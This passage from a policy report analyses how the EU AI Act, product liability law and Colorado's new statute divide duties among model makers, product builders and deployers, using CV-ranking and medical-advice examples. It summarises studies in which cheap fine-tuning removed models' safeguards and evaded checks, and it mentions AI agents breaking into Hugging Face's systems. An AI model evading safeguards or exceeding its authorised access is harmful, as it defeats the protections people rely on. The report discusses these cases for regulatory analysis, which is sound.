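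Article 25(4) is meant to close this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might supply, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page shows. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to allow penalties for breaches.

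A written agreement can be hard to get. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that many builders reach a model through a cloud service, so they have a contract with the cloud company but perhaps none with the model's maker. Builders who also buy fine-tuning data or connect their tool to a web search engine have still more suppliers, and the search company may not know that its service is part of a high-risk system.

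Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of openly licensed tools and components from signing agreements with builders of high-risk systems, but it does not exempt suppliers of general-purpose models. The maker of an open-weight model must therefore sign these agreements, even if it owes no documentation under Article 53 because its model is open. This is difficult because anyone can download the model, so the maker may not know who the builders are.

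Schnurr wrote this paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported the series, and they have an interest in how much suppliers must disclose. He worries most that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive will refuse to serve high-risk uses, including valuable ones such as medicine. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recommends sharing information through existing contracts. Companies would publish what they can, share confidential material privately, and give the most sensitive material only to regulators. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, could publish model contract terms.

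This is practical because a builder cannot contract with every company upstream. It would also spare small builders from negotiating each point with a much larger supplier. But it works only if every company in the chain has something useful to pass on, and a cloud service that only hosts a model may know little about its training.

#### The deployer

Article 26 sets out the retailer's duties. The retailer must follow the builder's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to overrule the tool, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and tell the builder and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions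 about them.

This division matches the three failures fairly well. The retailer is responsible for human review, the builder for the prompt and for testing the rankings, and the maker for information about the model. However, Article 53 does not require the maker to fix a bias that a builder reports. The maker might fix it anyway to keep its customers. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, but it is aimed at large-scale dangers, and a hiring bias may not qualify.

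### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), the retailer can take on the builder's duties in three ways.

The simplest is to put its own name on the tool. A contract may divide the work differently between the two companies.

The retailer also becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to the tool. This is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants to entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification.

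It is harder to say whether any of the following would be substantial on its own:

- using the tool for every job the company advertises
- retraining it on the last twelve months of applications
- changing the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings
- replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which the vendor would do.

Whether a later change needs a new assessment depends partly on how broadly the vendor wrote its first one. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but can cover more later changes. Schnurr wants to exempt routine updates so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems, and suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks for small changes that add up to a large one. But in hiring, replacing the model should rarely count as routine, because Gao and colleagues found that bias can reverse from one model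 to another.

The third way is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant. A company clearly does this when it connects an assistant to a script that ranks batches of CVs, even though it has not altered the assistant technically. Schnurr contrasts this with a company that licenses an assistant for all its staff. Its HR department still ranks candidates by hand but uses the assistant to summarise CVs, and some employees ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience.

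If using a chatbot to summarise or compare CVs counts as a change of purpose, many ordinary employers would need to complete a conformity assessment for it. But if it never counts, an employer could avoid the rules by asking for a comparison table instead of a ranking. A sensible test would be how much the output affects who gets an interview. The rules would then cover a table that replaces the CVs, but usually not summaries that a recruiter reads alongside them.

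#### The original provider's duty to help

When one of these changes happens, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. In June 2026 Schnurr complained that nobody knew what this cooperation covered. The amendment adopted the following month partly clarifies this by requiring the original provider to supply, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing.

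The original provider has no duty to help under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. So a vendor that excludes hiring to keep its assistant out of the high-risk category would also not have to help an employer who uses it for hiring anyway. That employer could have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs.

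It might still have a claim under Article 25(4), which contains no such exception. Schnurr calls the relationship between the two paragraphs unclear and asks whether vendors should need technical safeguards as well as a written prohibition. He also notes that the Act does not seem to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, which may therefore not know it has a duty to help.

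The exception is reasonable because a vendor that has honestly told customers not to use its assistant for hiring should not have to support those who do. But it leaves the employer least able to comply when nobody has tested the tool for hiring. The employer would have to either buy a tool built for hiring, which may be what lawmakers wanted, or keep using the assistant without complying, which would be cheaper if nobody checks for compliance.

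### The one-third rule

A builder may change the model as well as the product around it. If fine-tuning a model always made a company a model provider, thousands of companies would have to produce documentation under Article 53. The Commission therefore counts a company as the provider of a modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

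Take the model from the previous section, with 100 billion parameters and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The line is 3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters on one billion tokens takes:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

This is one five-thousandth of the line and would cost about $830 at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier. The builder would need five trillion tokens and about $4.2 million to reach the line.

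If a builder does not know how much compute the maker used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of a legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The last column below shows how much fine-tuning data it would take to reach the resulting cutoff for a model with 100 billion parameters.

| What the builder knows | Line for becoming a provider | Tokens needed |
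|---|---|---|
| Original compute was 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.6 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 56 billion |

The figure in the last row is one-ninetieth of the figure in the first, although both rows could describe the same model. If a maker keeps its training compute secret, its customer can therefore become a provider after doing about 1% of the fine-tuning that would otherwise be needed.

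The Commission made the rule relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, the same dataset could make someone a provider if they trained a large model on it but not if they trained a small one.

A builder that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes, summarise only the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the builder must also notify the Commission, assess systemic risks and reduce them. The Commission argues that the original maker could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large modification. In 2025 it expected few companies to cross the threshold, but thought more would as they used more compute for modifications.

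#### What the rule misses

A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) collects the evidence. Qi and colleagues (2023) made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with almost any harmful request by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Halawi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface to act on harmful instructions, evading the checks meant to prevent this.

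Cheap modifications can also make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute it would take to match the improvement from techniques such as giving a model a web browser or having it choose among several attempted answers. Most techniques improved the model by as much as a more than fivefold increase in compute would have, and many by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A better prompt, or software that runs the model in a loop, involves no training, so it adds nothing to the total counted under the one-third rule.

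These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since worked on stronger safeguards, so the costs may be out of date. But every fine-tune described here was far too small to fall under the one-third rule, and doubling or halving the fraction would not change that.

The fraction is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that a small fine-tune had changed a model significantly. Builders who want certainty will probably rely on the number. The duties would do little in the worst cases, because someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to document it. The rule matters more for honest builders, who may weaken a model's safeguards without realising it, but nothing in the rule prompts them to test for this.

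Williams and colleagues sketch a different test that might catch more of these cases. It would apply only to modified versions of models that the law already regulates. A builder would have duties if it knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or had another reason to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable. Such reasons might include a warning from the maker, a large improvement in the model's performance on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. The builder would have to register and show either that the modification had not raised the risk too much or that the builder had taken adequate precautions.

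This test would cover the ten-example fine-tune, whatever it cost, provided the builder knew what it was doing. The test works less well for accidental damage, because a builder that never tests the model may have no reason to suspect a problem. The maker could help by supplying a short set of safety tests to run after each fine-tune, and Williams and colleagues recommend something similar as voluntary guidance. They would not impose the downstream duties yet, partly because they found surprisingly few verified cases of modified models causing harm.

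### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is naturally the deployer's job, because it asks what a system will do to particular people in a particular place.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put an automated decision system into use. Officials' answers about the project, the algorithm, the data and the effects of the decision add up to a risk score. Departments also earn points for precautions, such as consulting the people affected, and those that earn at least 80% of these points may reduce their risk score by 15%. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, with upper limits of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

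Suppose a system has a risk score of 56%, which puts it in level III. With enough precautions, the score falls to 0.85 × 56% = 47.6%, which is level II. The system may then make decisions without direct human involvement, whereas at level III a human must make the final decision.

The questionnaire's scoring is quick and gives clear consequences, but some questions, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is hard to explain, work poorly for language models. For a proprietary language model, the answer to both is almost always yes, whether a department uses it to sort letters or to assess benefit claims. These answers raise every project's score without helping to separate risky projects from harmless ones.

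Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using it. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results, which don't include a score, to the national authority.

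The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that ranked job applicants would have to do the assessment, but the retailer would not. This gap is odd because a rejected applicant suffers much the same harm from either. However, data protection law will often require the retailer to assess the risks of profiling.

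The council could complete only part of the form from its own knowledge:

| Question | Who has the answer |
|---|---|
| Whom will the tool affect, and how often? | The council |
| Who reviews the rankings, and how can applicants complain? | The council |
| How accurate are the rankings, and does accuracy differ between groups? | The builder, for its own tests; the council, for its own applicants |
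| Could the training data put some applicants at a disadvantage? | The maker |
| When will the underlying model change? | The maker and the builder |

Article 27 partly allows for this, because the deployer can use the information that the system's provider must supply and rely on any existing assessment by the provider. This helps if the council bought a purpose-built tool. If its staff use a general-purpose assistant that excludes hiring, that information and assessment may not exist.

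Testing can make up for some of the missing answers. The council doesn't need to know what was in the training data if it can run matched pairs of CVs, like those Castleman and colleagues created, and see which candidates the tool favours. But the council can only test for problems it has thought of, and testing won't reveal that the maker will replace the model next month.

### How much should the law ask of the maker?

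European lawmakers once considered requiring far more. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed that general-purpose systems should meet high-risk requirements if anyone might use them for a high-risk purpose, unless the provider had excluded all such uses. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, objected that nearly every large generative model could be used in some high-risk way. Its maker, they argued, would have to analyse and reduce the risks of countless applications that might never exist, which only the largest companies could afford.

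They proposed minimum standards for all large generative models, and high-risk duties for those who use a model for a specific high-risk purpose. Developers would have to cooperate with those users and give them relevant information, with trade secrets protected. The final Act is close to this plan but adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission's 2026 draft on broadly marketed assistants moves partly back towards the Council's idea, since it would again make a provider responsible for high-risk uses it had not excluded.

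#### The case for heavier duties upstream

A few well-funded makers supply models to many builders, which are often small. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. No regulator could inspect all these models and organisations. But a maker that serves its model over the internet can check who its customers are, watch for dangerous fine-tuning, withdraw access, and correct a fault once for everybody.

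When many employers use hiring tools built on the same model, the model's maker is better placed than any one employer to notice that they all reject the same applicants. The maker does not have this advantage when the tools run on models from different companies.

#### The case against

A maker that is responsible for everything its customers do has a strong reason to forbid whatever it cannot predict. Williams and colleagues warn that it might ban useful modifications along with harmful ones, and that monitoring could require it to store customers' conversations for long periods. For a CV tool, the maker would be storing the personal data of applicants who have never dealt with it. Many of the controls don't work for open-weight models, because a maker cannot withdraw a copy that somebody has downloaded. Upstream rules can also leave the regulator with no direct power over a builder who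 causes harm. Williams and colleagues still expect that some upstream regulation will be necessary, and recommend that makers at least consider likely modifications when they assess their models.

The objection from Hacker, Engel and Mauer remains strong for duties that depend on context, because no maker could write one useful assessment covering warehouse recruitment, exam marking and border control. It is much weaker for duties that depend only on the model. The maker does not need to predict every use to tell builders how a model fails, warn them before replacing it, or investigate a bias that several of them report, and it can do these things with far less effort than its customers can.

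The EU has placed the first of these duties on makers, but a builder's right to a warning or an investigation depends largely on its contract. The exception in Article 25(2) removes much of the help available to an employer who uses an assistant against its terms. Lawmakers could narrow the exception to vendors that take reasonable technical steps to prevent the excluded use, such as having the assistant decline to rank a batch of CVs. Some recruiters would get around the refusals, and some harmless requests would fail, but recruiters would at least learn from a refusal that the vendor had not approved the tool for hiring.

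## Who is liable when a product built on someone else's model does harm?

Regulation sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong, while liability determines who pays the injured person afterwards. A regulator can fine a company that neglects its duties, but the fine does not compensate the victim, who usually has to sue.

Suppose a start-up adds a prompt and an interface to a large developer's language model and sells the result as an app that answers questions about medicines. A user asks what to do about a missed dose. The app wrongly tells her to double the next one, and she ends up in hospital. She could sue the start-up, the model's maker or both.

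### Negligence, strict liability and components

To prove negligence, the user would have to show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this caused her injury. She might argue that the start-up should have tested the app on common questions about doses. But there are few settled standards for how much testing is enough, and the start-up holds the records of what it did.

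Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product, no matter how careful it was. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers, while an injured person has to bear it alone.

The maker of a component can also be liable. If a faulty brake valve causes a car to crash, the driver can sue the valve's maker as well as the carmaker. If the valve was sound but the carmaker designed the brakes badly, the valve's maker usually isn't liable, although under US law it may be if it took a substantial part in integrating the valve into the design.

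Courts developed these rules mainly for physical goods, and they fit a general-purpose model awkwardly. The start-up sells access to software on somebody else's computers, which looks more like a service than a product, and strict liability has traditionally not covered services. The app also caused harm through words. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. In the United States, a defendant can also argue that the words are protected speech.

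Finally, the defect is hard to locate. The model may have learned something false in training, the start-up's prompt may have made it less likely to send people to a pharmacist, or the user may have named the wrong medicine. The app may also give the right answer when an expert repeats the question.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes clear that software is a product even if customers use it only over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old law still applies to an app already on sale by then, though a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can turn it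 into a new product.

It remains partly unclear whether the directive covers harm caused by an app's words, because its recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The start-up could argue that its app's answer is information, like the horseradish column. The user could reply that nobody wrote the answer, and that she is suing over software that malfunctioned when she used it. Her argument seems stronger, but the courts will have to decide.

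A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Judges must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor's written exclusions therefore help the vendor less in product liability law than under the AI Act, where they can keep an assistant out of the high-risk category.

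#### Which company is liable?

The start-up is liable for the whole app, including the model inside it. The model's maker is liable too if the model was defective and made the app defective. The maker has a defence if it can prove that the fault lay in the app's design or in the start-up's instructions. The result depends on what went wrong:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Start-up | Model's maker |
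|---|---|---|
| The model gets doses wrong whatever the prompt | Liable | Liable |
| The start-up's prompt discouraged caution | Liable | Has a defence |
| The start-up's fine-tuning weakened a safeguard | Liable | Probably has a defence, unless it authorised the change |
| The maker's update introduced the error | Liable if it consented to the update | Liable |

The last two rows follow from the directive's idea of control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control, which includes changes it authorised others to make. A model maker that sells fine-tuning as a service may therefore have authorised the change that caused the harm.

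When both companies are liable, the user can collect the full amount from either, which helps her if the start-up has no money. The company that pays can then claim against the other under national law. But the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the start-up had built its app on a model that a university released in this way, the start-up alone would be liable for the model's defects.

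A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A model's maker would struggle to use this defence for false answers, since everyone in the industry knows that models produce them, but the defence might work for a new kind of failure. Member states can remove the defence for certain products.

#### Proving the claim

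The user must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has made her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. That evidence could include the prompt, the logs and the test results. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

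If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence the defendant has. The start-up does not have the maker's training records, so the user has a good reason to sue both companies.

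#### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for purely financial losses.

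In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Her reply does not address compensation, which is the main purpose of liability law, and much of the Act is not yet in force.

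Some harms also occur before a product is on sale. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible during testing. Under the revised directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Companies also cannot claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, wants a new liability act to cover testing and development.

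### What US courts have decided

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of it to continue. A judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), so Garcia still had to prove her claims, and the ruling did not decide what had caused her son's death.

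The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about its ideas or expressions (Moen 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech organisation FIRE criticises her analysis of that issue as cursory.

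The claim against Google matters most for upstream companies. Garcia alleged that engineers built the underlying model at Google before leaving to found Character Technologies, and that Google later supplied the computing infrastructure. On these allegations, Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app and could be liable as a component maker, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product*. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

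This reasoning may not extend to a developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers through a standard interface. Such a developer rarely helps design each customer's product, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

No court will now test Garcia's allegations. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and the plaintiffs permanently dismissed the case on 15 October, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had also had trouble earning revenue. A plaintiff who could sue only the app's maker might win and still collect little, which makes claims against richer companies upstream valuable.

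#### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court for negligence and for defects in ChatGPT. OpenAI makes both the model and the product, so the case involves no dispute over which company in a chain is responsible. The company denied that it had caused his death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT, citing terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. That argument would be weaker under the EU directive, because OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT whatever its terms said.

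By 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a product liability suit by a North Carolina couple over Google's Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued laptop.

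#### Mobley v. Workday

The US case closest to the CV example relies on discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday's recruitment software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of those employers, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join.

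Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and there seems to have been no final judgment by early December 2026. If the theory survives, a vendor will not avoid discrimination claims merely because it does not employ the people it screens. It would be harder to call the maker of a general-purpose model an employer's agent, because the two may have no dealings with each other.

### Colorado's attempt to divide the blame

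Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' impact every year. Companies called the law unworkable. Levi and Ghaemmaghami report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block it, and that the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law. The state repealed the law on 14 May, before it took effect.

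Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's earlier AI law from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The new law covers tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and several other subjects. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws.

#### Who counts as a developer?

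Anyone who sells such a tool, or deliberately changes another product into one, is a developer. The maker of a component is also a developer if it designed or marketed the component for this purpose, but not if somebody builds the component into such a tool without the maker's actual knowledge. This gives a model's maker a reason not to ask what its customers are building.

Developers must tell deployers the tool's purpose, the kinds of data they trained it on (as far as they know), its known limits and harmful uses, and how to monitor it and review its outputs. They must also give notice of material updates, including changes to the model's parameters that are likely to affect its results. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool would therefore have a legal right to be told of a model change that might alter the rankings.

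A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law if its usage policy bans important decisions of this kind and no "person" markets, configures or intends it for them. It is unclear whether "person" includes a recruiter who pastes CVs into the chatbot against the policy. If the recruiter does not count, the employer may avoid the law's notice requirements by using an unapproved tool, though discrimination law still applies to the employer.

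#### Shares of fault

Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 50% of the fault to the employer, 30% to the tool's builder and 20% to the model's maker. If the builder is bankrupt, the applicant may lose the builder's $30,000 share, because the new law does not itself make each company liable for the whole amount. Under the EU directive, someone with a valid claim could collect the missing share from another liable company.

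A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This protects a vendor whose customer uses a scheduling tool to reject applicants, but not a vendor that advertises its tool for hiring.

### How contracts move the cost

Companies can agree to share the cost differently. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Some model makers indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but that promise does not cover claims over a biased ranking. Software suppliers also commonly limit what a customer can recover from them, often to the previous year's fees, and refuse to guarantee results.

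Suppose a builder pays a model's maker $60,000 a year, and their contract caps the maker's liability at one year's fees. The model turns out to rank older job applicants too low, and the builder has to pay 40 of them $30,000 each. It owes $1.2 million and can recover at most 5% of that from the maker. If the builder had also promised to indemnify the employer using its product, it would have to pay the employer's share too. Most of the cost would then fall on the builder, which may be the smallest of the three companies and may not have caused the problem.

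Colorado voids any contract term that makes one party cover another's liability for that other party's own discriminatory acts or omissions in such decisions. The rule has an exception for developers whose customers used the tool in a way the developer never intended, provided the developer supplied the required information. Companies can still buy insurance. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

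Under the EU directive, companies may divide the cost among themselves, but no contract can reduce what they owe the injured person. A manufacturer can agree to waive its right to recover money from a small company that supplied a software component. The directive gives no such protection to a start-up that buys a model from a much larger company.

### Who pays the rejected applicant?

In the earlier example, a retailer uses a builder's CV-ranking tool, which runs on another company's model. A 58-year-old applicant can show that the tool ranked her too low because of her age. She lost a chance at a job but suffered no physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm.

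| Law | Can she claim? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Rarely, because her loss is purely financial | Probably nobody |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, it does not cover discrimination by itself | Nobody |
| European laws against age discrimination at work | Yes | The retailer, which may try to recover the money under its contract |
| US federal discrimination law | Yes | The retailer, and perhaps the builder if the *Mobley* theory succeeds |
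| Colorado's discrimination law, with SB 26-189 | Yes | The retailer and the builder, by share of fault, and the model's maker if it counts as a developer |

In Colorado, each company's share of liability should depend on what caused the bias. If it came from the builder's prompt, such as a preference for "recent graduates", most of the fault is the builder's. If the retailer wrote that prompt or rejected people without reading their CVs, its share should rise. If the bias came from the model's training, the maker may deserve most of the blame but pay nothing because it did not know that anyone was using its model for hiring.

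The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped the applicant in Europe obtain evidence from the builder. The EU's new law on liability for software gives her no remedy, even though the AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use.

### Can liability replace rules made in advance?

The argument for relying on liability is that companies know their products better than regulators do. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and legislators don't have to guess which tests or safeguards will work. Liability is attractive for general-purpose models because no rulebook can list all their uses. It also spares companies with harmless products the cost of compliance.

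The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability deters too little if companies cannot pay for the harm they cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue. Character Technologies' bankruptcy illustrates the first problem, which would be far worse if a model helped somebody cause a disaster that killed thousands of people.

Hiring illustrates the second. Suppose a biased tool costs 1,000 older applicants an average of $5,000 each, or $5 million. Most never learn why they were rejected, and only 2% sue and win, so the companies pay $100,000. Correcting the tool for $500,000 would prevent the entire $5 million loss, but it would cost the companies five times what they would save. Colorado's law should help a little, because employers must tell rejected applicants within 30 days what part the tool played. But applicants still can't see how the tool ranked everyone else.

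Lawsuits are also a slow way to set standards. *Garcia* lasted almost two years and ended without a decision on whether the app was defective, so other developers did not learn which safeguards would have been enough. And when many employers' models reject the same applicants, as Bone and colleagues found, a court may have no single company to blame.

Safety rules set in advance can make liability easier to prove. In the EU, if an injured person shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule, the product is presumed defective. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would probably count as such rules where they protect health and safety. By postponing those requirements, EU lawmakers have also made it harder for people injured by high-risk systems in the meantime to prove their claims.

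## Do model cards and similar documents tell users what they need to know?

An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool learns about it mostly from documents that other companies wrote. Colorado's new law and the EU's AI Act both require such documents, but a document can satisfy the law and still leave out what the employer needs to know. Researchers designed the best-known format, the model card, for models that did one job.

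### Model cards and datasheets

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page record. The record has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the groups and conditions across which performance might vary, such as age or skin type. The paper includes sample cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

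The intended-use section also lists uses to avoid. One of the paper's examples warns against giving a model passages shorter than 100 tokens.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each group of people and for combinations of groups. Suppose a developer tests a CV-scoring model on 400 qualified applicants, 100 in each combination of age and sex, and counts how many it wrongly rejects:

| | Men | Women | Total |
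|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 of 200 |
| 40 and over | 30 | 10 | 40 of 200 |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The model rejects 20% of men, of women, of younger applicants and of older ones, so it looks fair when sex and age are checked separately. But it rejects 30% of younger women and 30% of older men, three times the rate for everyone else. The developer can find this out because each rejection is either right or wrong, and because the developer knows from the intended use which groups to compare.

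A datasheet does a similar job for the data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the questions a datasheet answers include who created the dataset and why, whether it identifies groups by race or gender, and whether the people in it knew their data was being collected. A datasheet for the CVs used to train Amazon's hiring software could have shown the company that most of them came from men.

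Both formats work less well for a general-purpose model. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they like, so a developer could write "answering questions and helping with writing", which would not help a recruiter decide whether to use the model. Reporting results by group requires a separate measure for every task. Nobody can ask everyone who wrote trillions of words of web text whether they knew it was being collected. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the original model card has no dedicated section for safety tests, which matter much more for a model that can do many things.

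### System cards

Leading developers now publish system cards, which cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. A document about the model alone could not explain, for example, why Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 answer some requests differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

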